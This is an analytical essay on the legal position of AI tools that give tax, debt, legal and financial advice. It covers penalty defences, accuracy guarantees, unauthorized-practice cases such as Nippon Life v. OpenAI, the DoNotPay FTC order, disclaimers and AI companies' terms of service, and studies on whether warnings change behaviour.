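Robert Wood, a tax lawyer, thinks the reasonable cause defence will usually fail for taxpayers who relied on AI. In *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause—Not For AI Tax Research* (2026), he attributes this view to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office inside the IRS that helps taxpayers. The page he links to, the Service's *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024), tells taxpayers not to rely solely on AI and reminds them that they are responsible for their returns, but it does not mention penalties or reasonable cause.

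For a taxpayer who relied on a chatbot, the hardest part of the *Neonatology* test is showing that the adviser was a competent professional. A chatbot holds no licence, and the Treasury's regulation on the defence describes advice as the analysis or conclusion of "a person, other than the taxpayer". The taxpayer could argue that the company deploying the chatbot is a person and that the chatbot's advice is the company's. This argument has some force if the IRS treats the company as a preparer, since it would be awkward for the agency to penalise the company for its substantive advice and then tell the customer that there was no adviser. But the preparer and reliance rules have different purposes. A preparer needs no expertise, whereas reliance is reasonable only if the adviser seems to have some.

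The requirement to give accurate information may help users of AI agents. In *Bunney*, the court blamed what the customer typed. But an agent that reads someone's documents and decides what to ask has more control over the information than a fixed form does, so a user who answered every question truthfully can argue that the agent was responsible for an omission. DAPLab's tests with simulated taxpayers found that such omissions are common.

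Good faith is harder to show when the deployer has warned the user to check the agent's answers with a professional. But a warning on every page does little to help a layperson identify which answer is wrong. A court would probably look at the taxpayer's own effort, which the regulation treats as generally the most important factor. Someone who gave the agent all the documents, asked about the unfamiliar item, compared the answer with the IRS instructions and saved the conversation would resemble Olsen, unlike someone who typed one sentence and filed the result.

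The safest course for now is to use AI through a professional. If a CPA gives wrong advice after using a chatbot, the client has still relied on the CPA, but Gray Reed considers it unsettled whether that reliance meets the test. The client seems to have a good argument, since few clients know how their accountant reached an answer, and Circular 230 makes the accountant responsible for checking it.

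In *The TurboTax Defense*, Mock and Shurtz urged the Treasury to issue rules on when taxpayers may rely on software. Such rules would also be useful for AI. For example, the Treasury could excuse a user who gave complete answers to a tool that had passed an independent accuracy test. This would also give companies a reason to have their tools tested.

### What accuracy guarantees cover

If the defence fails, the taxpayer may be able to recover some of the money under the tax company's guarantee. Intuit's guarantee for Credit Karma Tax covers penalties and interest if a tax authority penalises the taxpayer because of a calculation error. H&R Block, the largest chain of tax offices, has made a similar promise for its do-it-yourself software in past seasons, limited to arithmetic errors by the program and capped at $10,000.

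If the program had miscalculated in the $8,000 example, either guarantee could pay the full $2,663, but neither would normally pay the $8,000 of tax. H&R Block has sold a separate plan, mainly for returns prepared by its staff, that reimburses part of any additional tax.

The word "calculation" excludes many of the errors that AI is likely to make. Suppose Credit Karma Tax's AI tool tells a user that a $30,000 payment is a tax-free gift when it is income. The user leaves it out, and the program adds up the remaining figures correctly. Intuit could say that there was no calculation error. The user could reply that the wrong answer came from the product and that Intuit advertises "100%" accuracy, but the ordinary meaning of "calculation error" favours Intuit.

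The table applies the defence and the guarantees to four causes of the same $8,000 understatement.

| Cause | Can the taxpayer avoid the penalty? | Would a calculation guarantee pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The program applies an outdated formula to correct entries | Possibly, if a careful user would not have noticed | Yes |
| The user mistypes one figure | Possibly, after careful checking, as in *Olsen* | No |
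| An AI tool wrongly says that income is tax-free | Undecided; *Huang* raises a similar claim about ordinary software | Probably not |
| A CPA who has all the facts gives the same wrong advice | Usually | No; the client would have to claim against the CPA |

A guarantee limited to penalties and interest doesn't cover mistakes that cause a taxpayer to overpay. If an agent overlooks a $2,000 credit, the IRS charges no penalty, so the guarantee pays nothing. The taxpayer loses the $2,000 unless someone notices the mistake and files a corrected return, generally within three years.

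## When do budgeting, debt and estate help need a licence?

Anyone in the United States can charge for budgeting help without a licence, as they can for tax preparation in most states. Even the CFP mark, the best-known credential for financial planners, comes from a private body. A company can therefore sell an AI agent that sorts card payments, sets a grocery limit and works out how long a debt will take to pay off, as long as the company doesn't deceive its customers.

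Many people who need a budget also need other kinds of help, and different laws govern them. Suppose a woman with $18,000 in credit card debt asks an AI agent for a spending plan. The plan isn't enough, so over the next few months she asks the agent to negotiate with her card issuers, improve her credit record, find her a cheaper loan and choose life insurance. Eventually she asks it to prepare a bankruptcy petition and a will.

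| What she asks for | Main law or licence |
|---|---|
| Negotiating her debts | State licence or registration for debt adjusters and debt-management companies |
| Repairing her credit | Credit Repair Organizations Act; registration or a bond in many states |
| Arranging a loan | Mortgage loan originator licence under the SAFE Act of 2008; state loan-broker laws for many other loans |
| Recommending an insurance policy | State insurance producer licence |
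| Preparing bankruptcy papers | Section 110 of the Bankruptcy Code; state bans on the unauthorized practice of law |
| Drafting a will | State licence to practise law |

### Debts, credit, loans and insurance

Whether state debt laws apply depends largely on who deals with the creditor. The Uniform Debt-Management Services Act, a model law that a handful of states have adopted, covers companies that act as intermediaries between people and their creditors to obtain concessions such as a lower interest rate. The woman is negotiating for herself if she sends a letter that the agent drafted, but the deployer looks much more like an intermediary if the agent contacts the card issuer and agrees a settlement.

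New York requires a licence for "budget planning", its banking law's term for a paid arrangement in which a company distributes a debtor's money among creditors. Only nonprofits can get that licence. An app that only plans a household's spending doesn't need one.

The Credit Repair Organizations Act of 1996 creates no licence, but it covers companies that sell services or advice for improving a consumer's credit record or rating, and even companies that only claim they can improve it. A deployer can therefore break the law without contacting anyone. Companies covered by the act cannot take payment until they have fully performed the service, which is hard to reconcile with a subscription paid in advance. In *Stout v. FreeScore* (2014), a federal appeals court applied the act to a company that sold credit scores and monitoring for $29.95 a month, because it had advertised them as a way to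 improve credit. ChatGPT users can link an Experian credit report, so OpenAI would take a risk if it promoted that feature as a way to raise a credit score.

Outside banks, the SAFE Act requires a licence for individuals who take home loan applications and offer or negotiate the terms for pay. Only a human being can hold this licence. Many states also license the firm. Neither rule stops a chatbot from explaining how fixed and variable rates differ.

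Most states have similar insurance laws, which require a licence to sell, solicit or negotiate insurance. Soliciting includes urging someone to apply for a particular kind of policy from a particular company. An AI agent can explain the difference between term and whole life insurance, but a deployer that earns commission when its agent recommends one insurer's policy almost certainly needs a licence. A company can hold one if it names a licensed individual responsible for its compliance. Some states also license consultants who charge for insurance advice and sell no policies, and such a law could cover a paid chatbot.

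### What counts as practising law

The bankruptcy petition and the will raise the question of unauthorized practice of law, which means providing legal services without a law licence. Every state forbids it, but the states license lawyers separately and their highest courts usually decide what the licence covers, so there is no national definition. Utah's rule, reprinted in the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), covers advising or drafting documents for someone by applying legal principles "to that person's facts and circumstances". Illinois courts have used a broader description that includes all advice to clients on matters connected with the law.

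Under Utah's wording, a chatbot can explain what a trust is. But if it tells the woman that her will should include a trust because her son receives disability benefits, it has applied the law to her facts.

*Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026), a guide for state regulators, explains that state supreme courts have the final say over the unauthorized practice of law almost everywhere, but delegate daily enforcement to bar committees, disciplinary agencies or, in some states, executive officials. Most states treat unauthorized practice as both a civil and a criminal offence. Enforcement is rare and often starts with a complaint from a lawyer rather than from a harmed customer.

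Bans on practising law without a licence are also newer than the legal profession. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that many states let almost anyone practise law until the mid-1800s, and that an 1842 New Hampshire statute gave the right to every citizen over 21. Bar associations pushed for broader bans in the early twentieth century, after companies began doing legal work without lawyers.

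Courts had to decide when tax advice counts as practising law long before software raised the same question. In *Matter of Bercu* (1948), a New York court held that an accountant had practised law when he charged a company $500 for an opinion on deducting old city taxes. He did not prepare the company's return, and the court accepted that an accountant could answer such a question as part of preparing a client's return. In *Gardner v. Conway* (1951), Minnesota's highest court rejected that approach. A self-described tax expert had settled several legal points for a customer, such as whether the man was in a business partnership with his wife. The court allowed non-lawyers to prepare ordinary returns but reserved "difficult or doubtful" legal questions for lawyers.

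The two tests give different results for AI. Under *Bercu*, a tool that completes a whole return is safer than a chatbot that answers one stand-alone tax question, whether or not the company is a tax return preparer. Under *Gardner*, either is safe only if the question is easy. In practice, states have left tax software alone, and nobody proposes to shut it down, even though the Utah Supreme Court's working group on legal technology acknowledges that it would count as practising law under some states' definitions.

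### From form kits to software

The first major software case concerned Quicken Family Lawyer, a Parsons Technology program with more than 100 legal forms for home use. In January 1999, a federal court in Texas held that selling it was the unauthorized practice of law. *Skirting the Ethical Line* (2013) describes the program's warning that its information was not individualised and that users should use their own judgment. The court was more concerned that the program picked a form and adapted it to the user's answers.

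The Texas legislature changed the law while Parsons was appealing, according to the ABA Journal's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*. The Texas statute now excludes "computer software, or similar products" from the practice of law if the products "clearly and conspicuously" state that they are not a substitute for an attorney's advice. The appeals court then vacated the decision, so *Parsons* is not precedent, though its reasoning reappeared in later cases.

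In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a seller of online bankruptcy software was a petition preparer and had practised law without a licence. Section 110 of the Bankruptcy Code lets non-lawyers prepare bankruptcy papers for pay without a licence, but they must sign the papers and disclose their fees, and they cannot give legal advice. The customer had paid $219 for the software, which the seller advertised as an expert system that knew the law. The program chose where to enter each fact in his petition, selected the exemptions that let him keep some property, and supplied legal citations. The court called the service "personalized — albeit automated — counsel", but left open whether software would always count as practising law.

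LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, faced a similar claim from Missouri customers. Its website asked questions and used the answers to produce a will or business document. Employees, including non-lawyers, checked the answers for gaps, inconsistencies and spelling, according to Quimbee's *Janson v. LegalZoom.com, Inc*. Missouri allowed the sale of blank forms with instructions, but the court thought this service went further. It saw "little or no difference" between the questionnaire and a lawyer's interview with a client, according to a passage quoted in *Missouri Federal Court Says LegalZoom Could be Engaged in the Unauthorized Practice* (2011), on Eric Goldman's blog.

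In *Janson et al v. LegalZoom.com, Inc*, the US District Court for the Western District of Missouri refused to rule for LegalZoom without a trial, except on patent and trademark applications, which federal law governs. The parties settled before trial. LegalZoom did better in South Carolina, where the state's highest court approved a settlement in 2013 after a referee found that the software copied customers' own words into the blanks in its forms.

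As a rough test, the cases suggest that a company can sell someone a form and record their choices in it, but risks practising law when its software chooses the content. If the woman types "my sister" into the space for a beneficiary, the program is only recording her choice, but if it asks about her family and adds a trust for her son based on her answers, it has made a legal choice for her.

A language model that drafts a will from a conversation fails this test more clearly than the older programs did. Someone had written LegalZoom's clauses and the rules for selecting them in advance, so a lawyer could have checked every possible document. A language model can write a new clause for each customer, and the customer may not know there was a choice to make.

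The deployer of a general-purpose chatbot still has some good arguments. The court in *Reynoso* relied partly on the seller's boasts of legal expertise, whereas many chatbots carry warnings. The user also decides what to ask and can edit or reject the draft. These arguments would help a company whose chatbot occasionally writes a will more than one that sells an "AI estate planner", which they would help little unless it operates in a state with an exemption like Texas's.

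### The FTC and DoNotPay

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, accused the company of making claims it could not support. DoNotPay had not tested whether the service performed like a human lawyer or hired lawyers to check its legal features. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), the company also falsely claimed it could check a small business's website for legal violations using only an email address.

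DoNotPay settled the FTC's allegations without admitting or denying them (ABA Journal, *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*). The FTC (2025) voted 5–0 on 16 January 2025 to approve the final order, which required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

The FTC's order bars DoNotPay from making unsupported claims about any professional service, so it would still apply if the company relabelled its product a robot accountant or financial planner. But the FTC rejected requests to make the company audit its AI or warn users about errors. It also did not allege that DoNotPay had practised law without a licence. MillerKing, an Illinois law firm, made that claim in its own lawsuit, but a federal court dismissed the case for lack of standing because the firm had no concrete injury of its own.

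### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

A lawsuit against OpenAI raises the licensing issue directly. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026 over a customer's use of ChatGPT. The customer, Graciela Dela Torre, had settled a disability insurance claim with the company in January 2024 and given up any further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her she could not.

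According to Kalish's summary of the complaint, she uploaded the lawyer's correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. The reply was yes. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 court filings, one of which cited a case that did not exist. The court refused to reopen the first lawsuit, and she then added the insurer to a second one.

Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement and aiding her misuse of the courts. It seeks $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

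In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and use ChatGPT as a tool. Nippon Life replied that OpenAI is the defendant and is responsible for its tool. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and no ruling on OpenAI's motion had appeared.

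OpenAI's point about personhood is weak, because a company can break a licensing law through its software, as the seller in *Reynoso* did. Its point about self-representation is better, because Dela Torre chose to sue, signed her filings and was responsible for them. Kalish thinks an unlicensed friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law, but a court could distinguish a friend from a general-purpose product.

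Nippon Life also made its claim harder to win by relying on an Illinois statute originally written for unlicensed individuals, rather than a 1917 statute that bars corporations from providing legal services, which Kalish calls the obvious fit. Licensing laws also mainly protect the person who receives the advice, and Nippon Life was the opponent of the woman who received it. The judge could dismiss the claim for reasons like these without deciding whether ChatGPT practises law.

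### Is bad help better than none?

Licensing is meant to ensure that advisers are competent and that customers have a remedy. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) gives protection from abuse and fraud as another reason. Lawyers, for example, have to pass an exam, keep clients' secrets and avoid conflicts of interest, and they can lose their licence for serious misconduct. A client can also sue a careless lawyer, although few states require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance.

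Someone in debt may have less confidentiality with a chatbot than with a lawyer. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal court in New York held that attorney-client privilege did not cover a litigant's conversations with Claude, because Claude is not an attorney. If a debtor asks a chatbot whether to mention some jewellery in her bankruptcy petition, a creditor might later obtain the conversation. Other courts have protected some AI chats as preparation for a lawsuit, so the law is unsettled.

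The main argument against strict licensing is that most people who use an AI tool would not otherwise see a lawyer. Bednarz and colleagues report that more than 75% of civil cases in state courts have at least one side without a lawyer, and estimate that over 100 million Americans earn too much for free legal aid but cannot afford a private lawyer. To give some help to every household with a legal need, lawyers would each have to raise their unpaid work from about 30 hours a year to more than 900.

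Strict rules can also keep out the most useful tools. The Los Angeles Superior Court redesigned an online traffic-ticket assistant to use a driver's actual citation instead of explaining the options in general terms, and use more than tripled. But many states treat tailoring an answer to a person's facts as practising law. The same guide also gives a reason for caution. A family law chatbot that could not see the facts of a case was right only 60% of the time and proved too unreliable to release.

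The case for requiring a lawyer depends on what happens to someone who gets no help. A person who ignores a debt-collection suit usually loses automatically, so even a mediocre tool that helps them answer on time could leave them better off. If a person dies without a will, state law determines the heirs, and the result suits many families. A badly drafted will could be worse than that, and by the time anyone discovers the mistake, the person who made the will has died and can't correct it. The case is therefore stronger for a complicated will than for a simple answer to a debt suit.

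New York's law makes no such distinction. Upsolve, a nonprofit that offers a free bankruptcy tool, wanted to train volunteers to advise people on answering debt-collection suits with a short state form. A federal judge ruled in 2022 that banning this advice probably violated the First Amendment. In September 2025, an appeals court set that ruling aside and sent the case back because the judge had applied too strict a test.

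### Safe harbours and other reforms

The National Center for State Courts joined the calls for change in August 2025. NCSC's *Modernizing unauthorized practice of law regulations to embrace technology* urges state supreme courts and bar associations to allow responsible AI legal tools. States have so far taken or proposed two main approaches:

| State | What the company has to do | Legal effect |
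|---|---|---|
| Texas, since 1999 | State clearly that the product does not replace an attorney's advice | The product falls outside the practice of law |
| Colorado, since September 2025 | Provide lawyer supervision or quality checks, make disclosures, and have users acknowledge the service's limits | The regulator will generally not prosecute |
| Utah, draft of August 2026 | Warn users that the tool is not an attorney, can make mistakes and creates no attorney-client privilege | The service would be exempt from the ban |

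Colorado's non-prosecution policy is a three-year pilot that excludes matters such as incarceration and safety. IAALS's *Colorado's New Non-Prosecution Policy Seeks to Balance Innovation, Access, and Consumer Safety* explains that the policy has no force of law and is not a safe harbour, though the Utah draft describes it as one. A customer or competitor could still sue, and a later regulator could withdraw the policy.

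Colorado asks companies for evidence of care but gives them little security, while Texas gives them much more and requires only a short on-screen notice. A general-purpose chatbot could probably meet the conditions in Texas, or those proposed in Utah, with a prominent notice. It would be less likely to qualify in Colorado unless its deployer arranged for lawyers or other reviewers to check its legal answers. Bednarz and colleagues favour treating general chatbots more cautiously than tools built for a specific legal task. That seems sensible for bankruptcy and wills, but it would leave out the products people already use most.

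Utah's working group prefers notices partly because closer supervision has worked poorly there. Utah's "sandbox", which let approved companies test new legal services from 2020, authorised one service with little or no lawyer involvement, and it never launched. Meanwhile, consumers began using AI for legal help without approval. New York lawmakers, by contrast, are considering a bill to restrict professional advice from chatbots.

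A state exemption would not free a deployer from the other laws in the first table. If the woman lives in Texas and pays a company for an AI service that prepares her bankruptcy petition, a prominent notice may keep the company outside the state's definition of practising law. Section 110 is federal law, so if the company counts as the petition preparer, the section would still forbid it from advising her whether to file.

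## What does "not financial advice" achieve?

Under a Texas statute, a prominent notice can take legal software outside the practice of law. No federal statute does the same for the words "not financial advice". Companies use such disclaimers to try to avoid a licensing law, avoid owing the customer a duty of care, limit what they pay if they lose a lawsuit, and warn the customer to be careful. A disclaimer can serve one of these purposes well and fail at the others.

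### Avoiding a licence

Whether a company needs a license depends mostly on what it does. If its tool reads a customer's brokerage account and recommends selling a fund, calling the answer "information" doesn't change what the tool did. A company that meets the definition of an investment adviser is one regardless of its terms of service.

A disclaimer works best when it describes a real limit of the product. Roberts reports that Freya, the customer assistant at the brokerage firm Fidelity, answers personal finance questions but tells users very clearly that its responses are not advice. The disclaimer is true if Freya only explains things like how a retirement account works, but if it started telling customers which funds to buy, Fidelity would have to treat those answers as recommendations. A disclaimer is also some evidence that a company does not present itself as an adviser, which is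 one of the SEC staff's tests.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) go further than a disclaimer by forbidding customers to rely on Claude to buy or sell securities, or to get advice about financial products. The stated reason is that Anthropic "is not a broker-dealer or a registered investment adviser", but being unregistered does not show that it doesn't need to register. Anthropic has a better argument that it cannot be in the business of doing something it prohibits, though this argument is weaker if the company knows that many customers ignore the ban. Read literally, the terms also put a customer in breach if she connects her Claude account to a brokerage and lets Claude pick shares, unless Anthropic has separate terms that allow this.

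New York may limit how far disclaimers protect AI companies. State senator Kristen Gonzalez's Chatbot Liability Bill would let people sue companies whose AI chatbots impersonate licensed professionals. She told Roberts that it would cover unlicensed financial advice, but only substantive responses in which the chatbot presented itself as a financial professional. As introduced, the bill would not let a company escape liability merely by telling users that they are talking to a chatbot. If courts read the bill as Gonzalez does, though, it might not cover a chatbot that clearly denied being a financial professional.

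### Did OpenAI ban financial questions?

After OpenAI updated its usage policies on 29 October 2025, many people concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering legal, medical and financial questions. CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators, published a notice titled *OpenAI restricted from providing advice that requires professional licensing*, which listed investment strategies among the things outside ChatGPT's permitted scope.

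ChatGPT continued to answer such questions. The policy restricted how customers used the service, barring "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, an alert from the law firm Baker Donelson, explained that users could still ask for financial advice. According to the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Karan Singhal of OpenAI wrote that this was "not a new change to our terms" and that the model's behaviour was the same. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed on 3 October 2025 already contains the rule, which supports his statement about the terms.

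OpenAI has since clarified the rule. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, apply it to people who build or offer AI tools that advise others, so it doesn't cover someone who asks ChatGPT about her own pension. The policies also forbid customers from suggesting that the AI itself holds professional credentials.

Under the rule, the law determines which advice needs a licence. If a start-up used an OpenAI model to run a stock-picking app that required registration, with no licensed person involved, OpenAI could cut off the start-up's access even if the SEC never acted. The rule governs OpenAI's customers, so it does not restrict ChatGPT's finance feature, which can discuss a user's investments without a professional involved.

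Anthropic is stricter with companies that build on its model. Under its *Usage Policy* (version of 12 November 2026), a qualified person must review personalised recommendations about specific investments, advice on an individual's taxes, and prepared tax returns before they reach someone who might rely on them. That person remains responsible for their accuracy. The reviewer needs a licence only if the law requires one, but the review is compulsory either way. A company that used Claude to draft tax returns and sent them straight to customers would break the policy, even in states where anyone can prepare returns. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes the change as a clarification of its requirements for high-risk uses.

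### Preventing a duty of care

The best-known example of a disclaimer that worked is an English case, *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963). An advertising agency asked a bank whether a client could pay its debts. The bank gave a favourable reference "without responsibility", the client failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords accepted that a careless statement can make the speaker liable for financial loss, but held that the bank owed the agency no duty of care because of the disclaimer.

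US courts reach similar results by asking whether the person who lost money was justified in relying on the statement. A clear disclaimer helps the company, especially if the company gave a single free answer to a stranger. It helps less if the company charges a subscription, invites the customer to link her accounts and advertises its answers as suited to her life. When OpenAI announced its finance feature, it warned that ChatGPT is "not a replacement for professional financial advice" and, on the same page, promised guidance that is "more personal and complete".

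OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) tell users not to rely on ChatGPT's answers as their only source of information or as a substitute for professional advice. A user who checked an answer against a second website that was also wrong could argue that ChatGPT was not her only source, but OpenAI would reply that she should have asked a professional.

Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, thinks people have some responsibility to understand that the machine is not their lawyer or financial adviser. That is fair when a chatbot's answer is plainly general, but less fair when the answer is based on three years of someone's transactions and gives figures to the dollar. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal sided with a customer over a chatbot's wrong answer about a fare.

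### What the companies' terms say

The table compares the US consumer terms of three AI companies with the terms for two financial companies' AI tools. For Google, it uses the *Terms of Service* of 22 May 2024 and the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* of 17 December 2024. Intuit and Fidelity add their AI tools to services they already sell, so a customer's rights depend largely on the contract for the existing service.

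| Company and date | Financial advice | Payment for mistakes | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: terms of 1 January 2026, policies of 20 November 2026 | Users may ask, but output does not replace a professional; tools that give others licensed advice need a professional's involvement | At most $100 or 12 months' payments, whichever is greater | Individual arbitration, with a 30-day opt-out, or small claims court |
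| Anthropic: terms of 8 October 2025, policy of 12 November 2026 | Consumers may not rely on Claude for trading or financial advice; a qualified person must review personalised investment and tax advice | At most $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater | Courts in San Francisco |
| Google: terms of May 2024, policy of December 2024 | Users should not rely on the service for financial advice; no automated decisions that harm people's rights in finance without human supervision | At most $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | Courts in Santa Clara County, California |
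| Intuit: Credit Karma Tax, launched in 2026 | Helps users prepare and file returns; expert review costs extra | Guarantee covers penalties and interest after a calculation error | Individual arbitration or small claims court |
| Fidelity: Freya, March 2026 | Answers questions but says the answers are not advice | Depends on securities law and the account agreement | Usually FINRA arbitration |

For a customer who has paid $20 a month for a year, OpenAI caps its liability at $240 and Anthropic caps its liability at $120. If a wrong answer cost her $5,000 and she won a claim against OpenAI, she could recover less than 5% of her loss, assuming the cap holds. OpenAI also excludes lost profits and other indirect losses. Anthropic disclaims even direct losses, although having a cap seems to imply that it might owe something.

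The two companies also differ on who pays if a third party sues. OpenAI asks only businesses to cover its costs, while Anthropic asks consumers too, including for claims arising from their breach of the terms. A consumer who broke the terms by trading on Claude's advice could in theory owe Anthropic money if a third party sued over it.

OpenAI also forbids customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including financial activities, without human review. The reviewer does not have to be qualified, so a user who approves her own trade probably satisfies the rule. Letting an agent trade a large part of someone's savings overnight with approvals switched off probably breaks it.

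### Hedge clauses

A registered adviser has much less freedom than an AI company to limit its liability. In its 2019 interpretation of fiduciary duty, the SEC said there are "few (if any) circumstances" in which an adviser's contract with a retail client could lawfully include a hedge clause that claims to excuse the adviser from liability when the client has a right to sue that can't be waived. Even if such a clause has no effect in court, a client who believes it may never complain.

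The SEC's *In the Matter of ClearPath Capital Partners, LLC* (2024) concerned a California adviser, managing about $147 million, that had told clients it was not liable for mistakes short of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of the law. One of its contracts added, with emphasis, that clients kept all their rights under the securities laws. The SEC still found the clauses misleading because a retail client who read them might not pursue a claim. ClearPath paid a $65,000 penalty, which also covered late accounts for its private funds.

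The clauses in the SEC's *In the Matter of FamilyWealth Advisers, LLC and FamilyWealth Asset Management, LLC* (2026) were worse. One made clients cover the firms' losses, even those caused by the firms' own "willful or intentional misconduct". After an SEC examination, the firms took that language out of new contracts in spring 2024, but until December they kept another clause that excused ordinary negligence. Meanwhile, FamilyWealth Advisers stated in its compliance manual that its contracts contained no hedge clauses. It agreed to pay $85,000 for these and other violations.

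Both orders are settlements and bind nobody else. McDermott's *SEC targets investment advisory agreements with latest settlement* points out that the SEC did not claim FamilyWealth had misled any client. Neither order identifies which legal claim a client might have wrongly believed she had lost. The SEC's reasoning still makes sense for ordinary customers, who can hardly be expected to know which rights a contract can take away. According to an article on JD Supra, SEC staff in an earlier case against Comprehensive Capital Management saw no evidence that retail clients would understand a sentence preserving their rights.

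The SEC has already applied this position to a chatbot. Global Predictions, one of the two firms in the 2024 AI-washing cases, used a chatbot to recommend how users should divide their investments, according to Latham & Watkins' *SEC Announces First Ever Enforcement Actions for AI Washing*. The firm tried to free itself by contract from "any claim or demand" on any legal theory (Stradley Ronon, 2024).

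OpenAI and Anthropic limit their liability "to the maximum extent permitted" by law, or words to that effect. The SEC did not accept similar wording from ClearPath. If a court decided that either company was an investment adviser, its $100 liability cap could therefore itself be a violation.

### Consumer law and arbitration

Companies that are not advisers still have to obey consumer protection law. The FTC Act bans deceptive practices, and courts judge an advertisement by its overall impression. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company mailed people cheques for about $3.50. Small print on the back explained that anyone who cashed one was signing up for paid internet service. A federal appeals court found the mailing deceptive even though the small print was accurate. An app that advertises "your personal wealth adviser" and puts "not financial advice" at the bottom of the page could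 be deceptive for the same reason.

Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, though they often can under similar state laws. In June 2024 the CFPB warned financial companies that an unenforceable term in a consumer contract can itself be deceptive, a position close to the SEC's on hedge clauses. The CFPB withdrew that guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents.

California law governs the terms of all three AI companies in the table. California courts can refuse to enforce a term as unconscionable if the company imposed it unfairly and it is far too one-sided. Customers cannot negotiate these terms, which helps show unfairness in how they were imposed, but it is harder to show that they are too one-sided. A company that charges $20 a month to answer any question has a decent reason to limit its liability for a single answer. That reason is less convincing for a feature built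 around brokerage accounts, where a large loss is easy to foresee.

Section 1668 of California's Civil Code sets a firmer limit by voiding contract terms that excuse a company from liability for its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's highest court held that a company cannot cap its damages for wilful injury either. A $100 cap should therefore not protect a company that deliberately steered users into bad investments for a commission, and it might fail if the company had broken a licensing law. The cap is much more likely to hold if the loss came from a model error that the company did not intend.

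An arbitration clause sends a claim to an arbitrator instead of a court, and a class-action waiver requires each customer to bring it alone, which few people will do over $240. The Supreme Court largely protected such waivers in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). OpenAI lets users opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account, and either side can use small claims court, which in California hears individuals' claims of up to $12,500. If at least 25 people with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company handles them in batches of up to 50. Anthropic's terms contain neither an arbitration clause nor a class-action waiver, so its customers could try to sue together in San Francisco.

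Courts enforce arbitration clauses only if customers had reasonable notice of them. TurboTax customers sued Intuit, claiming it had steered them into paying when they could have filed for free. In 2020 a federal appeals court sent the case to arbitration because it found that Intuit's sign-in page had given enough notice of the clause. But the clause did not bind the states, which brought their own case over the same practice. In 2022 Intuit agreed to pay $141 million to about 4.4 million people, roughly $30 each, without admitting wrongdoing.

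### Do warnings change what people do?

Hardly anyone reads terms of service. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visits to 90 software companies' websites and found that only one or two in 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2020) asked 543 students to join an invented social network, and 98% missed a clause in the terms requiring them to hand over their first-born child.

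A warning next to the answer is easier to see, but that doesn't mean it works. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short texts about finance, medicine and AI, and collected 378 ratings. The finance texts carried the sentence "This is general information, not financial advice" in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top, or had no disclaimer. People rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5:

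| Disclaimer | Average reported influence |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| Small type at the end | 3.23 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |
| Bold type at the end | 3.40 |

The largest gap is 0.28 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the effect of placement was not statistically significant. The result in the first row is a bigger problem for the study, because people reported being moderately influenced by a disclaimer that was not there. Their ratings may be a poor measure of what affected them.

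Todkar also suggests that disclaimers can make AI seem more trustworthy, based on written comments such as one from a participant who gained confidence because the AI seemed aware of its limits. The idea is plausible, but the study reports trust by subject and writing style, not by whether a disclaimer was present, so it cannot show whether warnings affected trust. The participants were also mostly male and highly educated.

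*Worthless Warnings?* (2010), by Mercer, Palmiter and Taha, provides better evidence on financial warnings. It tested the standard disclaimer on mutual fund advertisements, that past performance does not guarantee future results, and found no effect on how people responded to a fund's high past returns. A blunter warning that high returns generally don't last worked much better.

The most relevant experiment on AI is in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025). They gave 400 people logic questions or estimation tasks, let them answer alone, and then showed them a language model's advice with one of three safeguards, including a disclaimer. The safeguards made people less likely to follow wrong advice but generally did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. In personal finance, fewer people could make a bad investment, but more could ignore sound advice to pay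 off a credit card.

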